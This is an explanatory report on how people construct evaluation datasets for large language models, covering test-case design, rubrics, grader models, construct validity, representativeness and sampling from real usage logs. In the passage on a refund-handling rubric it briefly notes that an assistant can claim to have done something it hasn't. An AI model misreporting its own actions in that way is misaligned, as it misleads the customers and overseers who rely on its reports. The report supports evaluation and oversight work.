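# The role of human judgement in constructing evaluation datasets for large language models

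## What is an evaluation dataset, and what decisions go into making one?

An evaluation dataset is a set of test cases, with a way of scoring the answers, for measuring what a large language model does. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and generate text in reply. To evaluate one, a team runs it on every test case, scores each answer and combines the scores, usually into a percentage. The team keeps the test cases out of the model's training data, because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the ability being tested.

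People do most of the work of making an evaluation, although software does most of the work of running it. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues, 2026) divides the human work into three jobs: using specialist knowledge to set the tasks, finding a reliable way to score them, and making sure the scores justify the conclusions people draw. None of these jobs has a settled method. Consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have published advice based largely on their own experience.

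### The parts of a test case

OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a guide for software developers, gives the example of an online shop whose support assistant runs on a language model. A customer writes, "What's the status of my order?" This message is the input. The assistant also needs context: the shop's standing instructions, any earlier messages, and tools such as a function that looks up an order by its number. Whoever writes the test case has to supply all of this, including an invented order for the assistant to find.

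The case also needs a standard for a good answer. In the simplest version of the example, the model only sorts the message into one of five categories (order status, return policy, technical issue, cancellation, other). The reference answer, a response that someone wrote or approved in advance, is then a single label, and a line of code can check whether the model's label matches it. If the model has to write a full reply, many wordings are acceptable, so the team may instead write a rubric, which is a list of criteria. In this example, the reply must give the order's status, the estimated arrival date and the tracking number.

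Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a harder case in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. Under its rubric, the assistant should show empathy, explain the resolution clearly and ground its reply in the policy it looked up. Software checks that the assistant verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns. It also checks that the shop's records list the refund as processed, because an assistant can claim to have done something it hasn't. Each of these criteria reflects somebody's view of good service. A shop that cared less about empathy, or capped refunds at $50, could score the same conversation differently.

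Finally, a case can carry descriptive labels. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025), written at Google, recommends tags, such as topic or difficulty level, that show how varied the set is. It also suggests attaching grounding information, which is background material that helps a judge check facts and should not come from the system under test. A third kind of label lists the terms, steps or fields that a reply must contain. The guide notes that these lists need to be audited for correctness because they can be used directly in scoring.

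### What the dataset is for

The same customer question could appear in datasets with different purposes. Public benchmarks exist to compare models. For example, Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam in November 2026 with 544 simple, everyday prompts. It tests whether models answer correctly every time, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Public benchmarks age quickly. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, now lists the once-standard tests MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond as "legacy". A shared benchmark can also have secret cases. NIST runs a programme that compares models on test data their developers have not seen, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

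A product team faces a narrower question, which is whether to release a particular assistant with its own instructions and order database. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) separates "frontier" evaluations, which measure a model's performance across domains, from "contextual" ones, which a team builds around its own product or workflow. Contextual evaluations usually stay private. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models. Several had used public leaderboards to shortlist a model, but none ran the big benchmark suites to evaluate the finished product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for that. Nineteen volunteers can't show how common that view is, but the reason for it seems to apply widely, since public benchmarks don't cover the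 details of a specific product, such as a shop's refund policy.

Safety evaluations look for harmful behaviour, such as producing misinformation or hate speech. For the support assistant, a safety case might involve a stranger trying to get another customer's address. *Best Practice*, a 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, distinguishes capability tests (how well the model can do something), propensity tests (how likely it is to behave a certain way) and safeguard tests (in which people deliberately attack the system). A dataset made for one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another. For instance, a dataset that tests how well a model can write malicious code does not measure how often it would write any unprompted.

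Public and private safety datasets have also diverged. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those in industry said their own safety decisions relied on deliberate attacks, user logs and user feedback, not on published benchmarks.

### The order of work

Teams make a dataset in roughly this order: define the construct, choose a sampling frame, select or write cases, set the standard for a good answer, check the cases, and revise the set. They often return to earlier steps, but the order matters because each choice limits the ones after it.

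The construct is the ability or behaviour that the dataset should measure. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the purpose of an evaluation "shapes every decision that follows". The five-phase life cycle for medical benchmarks in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) also starts here, and the paper warns that exam performance may not correlate with usefulness in practice. At the shop, someone has to decide whether "good support" means accurate information, a quick resolution or a satisfied customer. Construct validity concerns whether the scores reflect the chosen construct and nothing else.

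The sampling frame is the collection from which the cases are drawn, such as last month's conversations or the queue of bug reports. Choosing it means deciding whose experiences the dataset can include. A frame of complaints, for example, leaves out users who got good answers, and Rudd and colleagues caution that user feedback leans towards bad experiences.

Next the team picks cases from the frame, or writes them where the frame has gaps. Sampling methods can do part of this, but people still decide how many cases to have and which rare events deserve a place. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks that come from real failures. Rudd and colleagues give a formula that leads to a larger number:

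n = z² × m(1 − m) / ε²

In this formula, n is the number of cases, z reflects the confidence level (1.96 for 95%), m is the score the team expects and ε is the margin of error it will accept. For an expected score of 80% and a margin of five percentage points, n is about 246. With 50 cases, the margin would be about 11 points. The two pieces of advice are compatible because early changes to a product tend to have large effects that a small set can detect. But the formula assumes a random sample. Fifty hand-picked failures can show whether a fix worked, but they are poor evidence of how often the assistant fails in general.

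The selected questions also need to cover both cases where a behaviour is wanted and cases where it isn't. When Anthropic tested web search in its chatbot, it included questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. If it had included only questions that call for a search, a model that searches for everything would have scored well.

Setting the standard means writing the reference answers or rubrics, and then deciding what score is good enough. Anthropic's test of a well-written task is that two domain experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes. But one developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm, and needed several rounds of discussion and annotation. Teams also choose whether to measure success on a single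 attempt or across several, since models can answer the same question differently each time. An assistant that succeeds on 75% of attempts will get three out of three right only about 42% of the time (0.75³). Both figures describe the same assistant, but the second matters more to a customer who writes in every week.

Checking a dataset involves judging whether a failure is due to the model or to a flaw in the task. Anthropic recommends writing a working solution for each task, to prove that the task is solvable, and reading the records of many attempts. If a strong model fails a task in all of many attempts, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken, meaning that its flaws make the result uninformative.

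Revision is the step teams most easily skip. Of the five developers in the study by Li and colleagues, only one regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it. The others had no plans to, for reasons that included cost and no sign that anyone was using their work. Product teams have more reason to revise because users keep exposing new failures. For them the harder decision may be when to leave the dataset unchanged, since scores on the new version can't be compared with scores on the old one.

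### Who does the work, and what "golden" means

Researchers in universities and companies build most public benchmarks, while a wider group of people contributes to datasets for testing products. At Anthropic, a dedicated team owns the testing infrastructure, while domain experts and product teams contribute most of the tasks. OpenAI likewise advises against letting technical staff alone judge what serves customers best. A team can hire an outside labelling agency or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, for judgements that need no special training.

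Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed one such group for 12 weeks, a three-person university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The team first hoped to record real consultations with teaching experts, but gave up because recording might damage the trust those meetings depend on. Staged conversations with four participants produced too little material and took too long to clean. The developers then built a simulated lecturer that asked questions, and paid 18 experts to type replies, which produced over 130 "gold standard" dialogues. Experts also helped write the scoring criteria in workshops, but they found applying those criteria to whole conversations so tedious that the developers took over the task.

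This sort of data is often called "gold". Rudd and colleagues call a dataset golden if humans annotated it and silver if a model generated it. Golden sets suit tasks that need specialist knowledge, but they are slow and expensive to make, and annotators without deep expertise can still make mistakes. Silver sets are cheap and can avoid some privacy problems, but people have to monitor their quality. Rudd and colleagues suggest starting with some human or benchmark cases, generating more from them, and improving the mixture until it reaches the standard of a golden set.

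The boundary is less clear than the names suggest. In the chatbot project's "gold standard", experts wrote the answers but a model wrote the questions. The team later generated 1,000 more dialogues for training and did not have time to check them directly. If those dialogues had been used for evaluation, any errors in them would have directly affected the scores.

For judging a dataset of either kind, Rudd and colleagues propose five criteria, which they call the 5 D's.

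| Criterion | What it requires | One way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Defined scope | Cases match specific tasks the system has to perform | Build separate sets for components, such as order lookup, as well as one for the whole system |
| Demonstrative of production usage | Inputs resemble what real users send | Compare scores with user satisfaction; high scores and unhappy users point to an unrepresentative set |
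| Diverse | Cases cover the variety of the problem | Group cases by topic and difficulty, and measure how similar they are |
| Decontaminated | Cases do not overlap with training data | Give the model the start of a case and see whether it reproduces the rest |
| Dynamic | The set changes as the application changes | Audit regularly, add new cases, remove stale ones and keep track of versions |

This list is useful, but oddly, none of its five criteria concerns whether the reference answers are right. Elsewhere, the guide does call for an audit of required terms and fields, but a dataset could meet all five D's and still cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

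### Grader models, and where errors go

Someone or something has to apply the standard to each answer. Code can do it when the answer is a label or a number. For free text, older methods count the words that an answer shares with the reference. Rudd and colleagues show that a summary of the Apollo 11 mission that puts the astronauts on Mars can score higher than a correct paraphrase with "moon rocks" in place of "lunar samples", because nearly all the false summary's other words match the reference.

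Many teams therefore use a grader model, a language model that scores another model's output. It receives the customer's question, the assistant's reply and the rubric or reference answer, and returns a verdict, sometimes with reasons. It can recognise a paraphrase and work through thousands of replies. It also has biases, such as favouring longer answers and whichever answer comes first in a pair, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare a grader model's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. The Network also warns that automatic grading tempts people to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

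Even a perfect grader model can't correct for a faulty case. If the reference answer gives the wrong delivery date, the grader will mark a correct answer wrong because it doesn't match. In a set of 50 equally weighted cases, that one mistake lowers the score of every model that got the date right by two percentage points. Running the test again won't fix this, because repetition only averages out chance variation, and this error is the same every time.

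Real cases have been much larger. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI systems can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found ambiguous instructions, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because the listed answer was "96.124991…". After repairs the model scored 95%, though part of the gain came from running it in a less restrictive setup. Errors can also favour one model over another. The evaluation group METR found that the instructions for some tasks in one of its own benchmarks were to reach a stated score, but the grading required a higher one, so models that followed the instructions lost marks to models that ignored them.

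## How do teams decide what a dataset should measure?

A dataset can have correct reference answers and a reliable grader and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the online shop wants to find out whether its support assistant can apply the refund policy, but tests it with multiple-choice questions about what the policy says. The assistant could get them all right and still handle refunds badly, because real customers leave out details, change their minds and don't provide a list of answers to choose from.

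This test lacks construct validity. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test things, such as personality, that nobody can check directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) ties construct validity to the claims people base on a score, so it depends on the claim as well as the dataset. The refund quiz is good evidence that the assistant knows the policy but only weak evidence that it gives good support.

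### What counts as evidence of validity

One kind of evidence is what psychologists call content validity, meaning that the cases cover all the important parts of the construct. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can do arithmetic with large numbers.

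Teams can also check scores against an outcome outside the test. A medical exam has predictive validity if the models that do best on it are also the most useful to doctors. Establishing this takes a lot of work because someone has to observe doctors using the models.

The remaining worry is that something irrelevant drives the scores. To look for this, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or ranked them unreliably, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Two benchmarks that both measure social bias should rank models similarly, and their rankings should resemble each other more than they resemble those from tests of reasoning.

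When BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, is scored by accuracy, the result can reflect reasoning ability as well as bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might pick John because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish the two. Across models, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

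The format of a test had a large effect too. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a construct. A multiple-choice refusal test, for example, produced rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of refusal tests scored by a grader model. Desai and colleagues point out that low agreement between two benchmarks doesn't prove that either is badly made, because a word such as "safety" may cover several things that vary separately. Low agreement is still a good reason to read a benchmark's test cases before assuming that its name describes what it measures.

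### What benchmark builders usually do

To find out how often researchers attend to any of this, Bean and colleagues reviewed papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for benchmarks and language models narrowed 46,114 articles to 2,189, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed these to 522. In a check on 50 articles, the model had kept 89% of the relevant ones, so the review probably missed some papers. A team of 29 experts read the 522, accepted 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each accepted paper's construct, cases, scoring and claims.

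Most papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but about half of the definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 23 compared their results with results from a more realistic setting. When comparing models, 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, so readers of most papers can't tell whether a small lead is due to luck.

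Many teams also used convenience sampling, which means taking whatever cases are easy to get. Bean and colleagues give inconsistent totals for how many benchmarks did this. They report in their results that 12.3% relied on it exclusively and "another 27.0%" in part, which would make 39.3%, but their recommendations give 27.0% as the total. Either figure is well above the 17.1% that used random sampling for at least some cases.

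These percentages also depend on judgement. Two experts coded each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out private test sets and benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It is best read as a description of academic practice up to 2024, and large differences between the percentages are more reliable than the exact figures.

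### Can any dataset measure general ability?

Some constructs may be too broad for any dataset to measure. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that an ability such as "language understanding" has no fixed list of tasks, while a dataset always contains particular tasks that particular people chose. A high score therefore shows success on those tasks but can't stand for the whole ability, and adding more tasks doesn't change this. They compare general benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to hold everything in the world, though its rooms follow no system and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

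Their main examples are older than today's chatbots. The creators of GLUE, a 2018 benchmark for "general" language understanding, informally asked colleagues for ideas, received about 30 proposals and filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether existing systems still had room to improve. The final set was entirely in English and did not properly test negation. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Companies nevertheless treated success on such benchmarks as a sign of much broader progress. In 2021 Microsoft described beating the human score on GLUE's successor as a milestone towards "general AI".

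A finite sample can be enough, though. An opinion poll of 1,000 people works because the pollster can say who belongs to the population and draw from it at random. Nobody can do the same for every possible use of language. The argument is therefore strongest against datasets whose makers can't say what they sampled from, and much weaker against a test of, say, last month's order-status questions.

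A narrow, well-described test can support a narrow claim. GSM8K, for example, is a set of school mathematics problems written for the dataset and solvable with basic arithmetic. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, and object only when people treat the score as evidence of "logical reasoning". Even the narrow claim needs some care, since models have scored noticeably worse on new problems of the same type, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data. Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks, and suggest other methods, such as error analysis and adversarial testing, for broader abilities.

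There is some evidence that abilities go together, so that a test of one is informative about the rest. Desai and colleagues found that a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark often ranked models as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks did. But a ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough, which a team also needs to know. The correlations also cover only abilities that already have tests.

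Overclaiming was rare in the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed. The experts judged the claims consistent with the paper's own definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18. The definitions were often the weak point, because a paper can stay within its definition of "reasoning" and still leave readers with a much broader idea of what the score means.

### Representative of what?

Teams often say that a dataset should be "representative", but the word has several meanings, and each leads to a different dataset. The cases can represent the requests users make most often, the tasks with the most economic value, the tasks where mistakes do the most harm, or the tasks that current models do poorly.

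A hypothetical AI medical assistant receives 10,000 messages a month from a clinic's patients and staff. Of these, 7,000 are everyday health questions, 2,500 are requests to draft letters, 480 concern drug doses and combinations, and 20 describe an emergency such as a stroke. The clinic has the resources for 100 test cases and might divide them as follows.

| Type of request | Frequent in use | Valuable | Severe if wrong | Hard for current models |
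|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 70 | 21 | 10 | 5 |
| Letters | 25 | 75 | 0 | 55 |
| Doses and combinations | 5 | 4 | 40 | 35 |
| Emergencies | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5 |

The "frequent" dataset has the same proportion of each type of message as the message log. Emergencies are so rare that a random sample of 100 messages would contain none about 82% of the time.

The "valuable" dataset weights each message by the staff time it saves. If a letter saves 20 minutes, an everyday question two and any other message five, letters account for three-quarters of the total weight. A broader version, covering work that staff don't yet give to the assistant, would need tasks written by professionals.

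For the "severe" dataset, clinicians choose cases where a bad answer could injure someone. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses a similar case, in which a person who means no harm asks for the right dose of a drug, but the risk of accidental harm is high. The ten everyday questions in this dataset would each hide something serious, such as a headache that began after a fall.

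The team builds the "hard" dataset by running several current models and keeping the cases they fail, perhaps letters that have to reconcile contradictory records. This set is the most useful for developers measuring progress, since a test that every model passes can't show which model is better. It also goes out of date fastest, because what counts as hard changes with each new model.

The choice between the "frequent" and "severe" datasets can decide which product wins. Suppose assistant A correctly handles 96% of everyday questions, 80% of letters, 80% of dose questions and 70% of emergencies. The corresponding figures for assistant B are 88%, 84%, 90% and 95%. A wins by about 91% to 87% on the "frequent" dataset, B wins by about 92% to 77% on the "severe" one, and both results are accurate.

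More data would not show which dataset is right. The clinic can use message logs to see how often emergencies come up, time records to see how long letters take, and incident reports to see what happened after bad answers. But it still has to decide how many hours of saved typing would make up for one missed stroke, and its patients might answer differently from its finance director. Setting the pass mark requires a similar decision. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, while someone deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or more.

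A team can postpone part of the choice by reporting a separate score for each type of request. It can also include extra emergencies and then weight the results to match their real share of messages. But if it has to choose between A and B, it must still decide which errors matter most.

### Whether a benchmark contains what its name suggests

Once a team has decided what matters, it may look for an existing benchmark whose name fits. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for checking what such benchmarks contain. A user describes a need in ordinary words, such as "creating Matplotlib visualizations" (Matplotlib is a charting tool). A language model writes three sample test questions for that need, in different formats. The tool then searches about 70,000 cases from more than 20 benchmark suites for the ones closest in meaning, and a second model call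 removes those clearly off topic.

Ten practitioners checked the results, making 4,260 judgements in all. For requests suggested by other practitioners, they rated the retrieved cases' relevance at 0.70 on average, where 1 means relevant and 0.5 means partly relevant. The tool usually finds something useful, though not always an exact match.

Diddee and colleagues next took 20 broad abilities and wrote six variants of each. For writing a function, 87% of the retrieved cases were relevant for Python, 74% for C++, 29% for Java and 10% for Go, another widely used programming language. Relevance varied less for fiction, at 76% for fantasy stories and 52% for historical ones. A company that writes its software in Go could therefore choose a model for its high coding score even though hardly any of the test involved Go.

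The exact percentages may be unreliable because a grader model decided what was relevant in this experiment. In an earlier comparison on needs that already had a dedicated benchmark, the grader was much more generous than the human judges (0.88 against 0.58). A simple word-matching search found the same pattern of gaps, so the search method probably didn't cause them. The experiment measured what benchmarks contain, not what practitioners expect, so it can't show how many people the benchmarks' names mislead.

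Test cases can be on the right topic and still measure the wrong thing. Some of the models that did best on a multiple-choice test of facts about Hindu gods ranked near the bottom on cases about Hinduism from HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. One of those cases came from a guide to learning about ancient Hinduism, but a model could answer it correctly without knowing much about the religion.

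### Writing the decision down first

AI 800-2, NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks that software runs and scores, asks evaluators to define clear objectives first and then select benchmarks that meet them. Its practices are voluntary, and NIST intends them mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft. It recommends that before running any tests, evaluators should state why they are testing, define the construct precisely, and list what it excludes. If the construct has several parts, they should measure each one separately. They should also record what each benchmark they consider is meant to measure and whether it does, ideally after reading some of the cases. The Network notes that the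 standard depends on the purpose of the test. For example, one employer may want a hiring tool that misses no strong candidates, while another may want one that lets no weak candidates through.

For the medical assistant, "safe medical advice" would be too vague to meet this standard. A usable version might be "When an adult describes symptoms of a stroke or heart attack in English, does the assistant tell them to call an ambulance?" Anyone who reads the score can then see what it excludes, such as children and other languages. Writing the question down in advance also makes it harder to redefine success after seeing the results.

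AI 800-2 still seems to be a draft. NIST released it on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31. The Network's guidance, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced in July, still links to that first version, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. NIST has meanwhile moved on to uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with, for example, an ordinary internet search. Its November notice, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), invites comments on another draft until February 22. A clinic that cared about uplift would have to test its doctors with and without the assistant, rather than rely only on a dataset of the assistant's answers.

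## How are test cases sampled from real use?

A team that wants its dataset to represent everyday use has to start from production data, the records of real users' interactions with a deployed model. Before drawing test cases, the team excludes records it has no permission to use, removes personal details, deals with duplicates and sorts the rest by task. The remaining records form the sampling frame, and any later claim about "typical" use applies only to that frame.

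### From records to a sampling frame

A team that samples test cases from real use first needs permission to use the conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations to describe what people do with OpenAI's chatbot. A team building a test set would face similar decisions about what to include. The study excluded people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, people who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations, and banned or deactivated accounts. It also excluded business and education accounts, and it left out people who used ChatGPT without logging in because data on logged-out use only began in March 2025.

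The next step is to remove personal details. In the ChatGPT study, software stripped them from each message before a language model classified it, and the researchers never saw the text. A test set is harder to clean because people have to read the cases and the model under test needs the details. If a shop replaces a customer's address with "[ADDRESS]", its assistant can no longer check that the address matches the order. Replacing real details with invented ones of the same kind keeps the case usable.

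A test case also needs to include enough of the conversation to make sense. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a user who writes only "10 more", which can't be understood without the earlier request for cultural activities to do with teenagers. They therefore gave their classifier the ten previous messages as context.

Duplicate requests may be spam or may show what users need. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a network of automated accounts that all asked Anthropic's Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Traffic like that could fill a sampling frame with spam. But if 300 customers separately ask where their parcel is, the repetition shows a common need. A team can remove the automated traffic, then keep one copy of each remaining question with a count of how often it was asked.

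The team must also decide whether to sample messages, conversations or people. Suppose one customer has a 40-message argument about a refund, while 40 others each send a single question. A random message has an even chance of coming from the argument, but a random conversation has only a 1 in 41 chance of being the argument. Tamkin and colleagues used one method that gave longer conversations more weight and another that treated all conversations equally. For part of their study, Chatterji and colleagues took at most six messages from each user, which kept heavy users from dominating. The right choice depends on whether the team wants to know how many messages the assistant handles well or how many customers it serves well.

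### Who is missing from the records

Every exclusion removes a group of people who may differ from those who remain. For example, people may be especially likely to delete conversations about their health or money. A team usually can't check this, because checking would mean reading the conversations it has promised not to use.

People who gave up on the assistant are missing from the records too. If 1,000 customers write to the shop in Spanish one month, the assistant answers badly, and 800 never return, the next month's records will contain only 200 Spanish speakers, perhaps the ones with the easiest questions. The worse the assistant serves a group, the less that group appears in the sampling frame, so the score can rise because dissatisfied people have left.

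Samples of real use also leave out people who have never used the product. By July 2025 ChatGPT had reached only about 10% of the world's adults, according to Chatterji and colleagues. People who don't use it may have different needs, so a sample of existing conversations is weak evidence of how well a model would serve them.

Records also depend on what a product could do at the time. Requests involving images and other media grew from 2% of ChatGPT messages to just over 7% in a year, with a spike in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image-generation features. Over the same year, technical help fell from 12% to about 5%. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that this may be because programmers were increasingly using models through other tools. If so, chat records would show demand for code falling while the use of models for programming was growing quickly.

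Statistical weights can't fill these gaps, since they only change how much existing cases count. The shop could write new cases based on emails, phone calls, or interviews with customers who stopped using the assistant. When it reports the score, it should at least say who is missing.

### Describing use without reading private chats

To sort a frame by task, somebody or something has to read the conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given most of this work to language models. Anthropic's tool, Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights, works in stages:

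1. A small model reads each conversation and answers a question that an analyst has chosen, such as "What task is the model being asked to perform?" Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other personal details.
2. Another model converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into a chosen number of groups, or clusters.
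3. A larger model reads 50 answers from each cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a short title and summary.
4. The software drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model then checks the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary contains private information.

The software also groups the clusters into broader categories, and analysts see each cluster's title, summary and size. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. They tested the method on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Staff also compared 200 real conversations, which can be messier, with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main problem was that some summaries of long conversations left out requests.

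The privacy protection seems good but incomplete. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, an automated check found private information in about 10% of the raw text, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the cluster summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that a local copy of the system could still leak medical details from invented chats. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), outside testers hired to examine data that Anthropic released in August 2026 could not identify any users, but Anthropic still plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially. Under separate rules for safety investigations, a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts and read flagged conversations.

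Chatterji and colleagues used a simpler design in their ChatGPT study. They gave a model 24 fixed categories and asked it to choose one for each message, whereas Clio forms its clusters after reading the conversations. They then combined the categories into seven topics, three of which (practical guidance, seeking information and writing) made up about 77% of use. Fixed categories make it easier to compare one month with the next, but a new kind of request can go unnoticed under "other".

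Neither method produces test cases by itself. The shop can learn from a cluster called "help customers return damaged goods" that it needs such cases, but someone must still get permission to use real ones or write new ones to match. Anthropic has written new cases with help from a model. According to a reference page also called *Clio*, usage clusters informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's task preferences.

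### The human choices behind the categories

People decide how the software sorts conversations. With Clio, they choose the question to ask about each conversation, the number of clusters and the minimum cluster size. A question about the user's task groups a request for a poem about grief with other poetry requests, while a question about mood might group it with requests for emotional support. The minimum size matters most for rare events. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, and a handful of messages about strokes could be missed for the same reason.

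The wording of a question can create a category. If an analyst asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, the model will report a fault even in conversations that went well. Anthropic therefore recommends offering an answer such as "nothing notable". It also warns that the instructions for naming clusters slightly favour names that describe harm, so agreeing with a user may be labelled "uncritical sycophancy".

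These errors are hard to notice when nobody can read the conversations. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic had three outside research groups test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, before using them on private data. Some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic suspected that faulty wording had distorted the results of one question, so it removed them all from the data it gave the Oxford group.

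The ChatGPT categories involve similar choices. Asking for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times counts as seeking information, but asking for a personal training plan counts as practical guidance. Health shares a category with fitness, beauty and self-care, so a team can't get the share of medical requests from the published figures. A question about a drug might also count as a request for specific information. Even people find these distinctions difficult. A commentary also titled *How People Use ChatGPT* notes that Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifiers on 149 public conversations, and that the human judges' agreement on topic was only 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

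Anthropic recommends fixed categories over Clio's clusters for estimating how common each kind of request is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and each conversation goes into only one, even though roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. The clusters are more useful for finding out what a broad category contains. A team could use clusters to suggest categories and a classifier to count the requests in each, though automatic labelling also introduces errors.

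### Drawing the cases

Once the team has its groups, it can draw cases in two main ways. Uniform sampling gives every record in the frame the same chance of selection. The estimated pass rate is then the plain average:

p = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n

Here, n is the number of cases, and each y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Stratified sampling divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws a chosen number of cases from each. To estimate performance across all use, the team weights each group's pass rate by its share of use:

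p = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + … + Wₖpₖ

W is a group's share of use, p with a number is that group's pass rate, and k is the number of groups.

Suppose writing makes up 78% of an assistant's use, coding 20% and medical requests 2%. A team builds a set of 500 test cases and deliberately includes many more medical requests than a random draw would.

| Type of request | Share of use | Cases in the set | Pass rate | Share × pass rate | Expected cases in a uniform sample |
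|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 78% | 200 | 90% | 70.2% | 390 |
| Coding | 20% | 200 | 70% | 14.0% | 100 |
| Medical | 2% | 100 | 80% | 1.6% | 10 |
| Total | 100% | 500 | 80% (plain average) | 85.8% | 500 |

The assistant passes 180 writing cases, 140 coding cases and 80 medical ones, or 400 out of 500. This plain average of 80% mostly reflects how the team divided the set. The usage-weighted score of 85.8% estimates how often the assistant succeeds in practice. It is higher because writing, the assistant's best subject, makes up 78% of real use but only 40% of the test set.

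The extra medical cases make it possible to measure medical performance more precisely. A uniform sample would contain about 10 medical cases, but could easily contain 5 or 15 by chance. With 10 cases and a true pass rate of 80%, the margin of error is roughly 25 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. With 100 cases, it is about 8 points.

This extra detail has a small cost. For a uniform sample of 500, the margin of error on the overall score is about 3.1 points. For the stratified set, the margin is

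1.96 × √(W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + W₃²p₃(1 − p₃)/n₃)

which comes to about 3.5 points. The overall estimate gets slightly worse because the set has fewer writing cases, and writing accounts for most of the score. For a team that cares about medical errors, this is usually a good trade.

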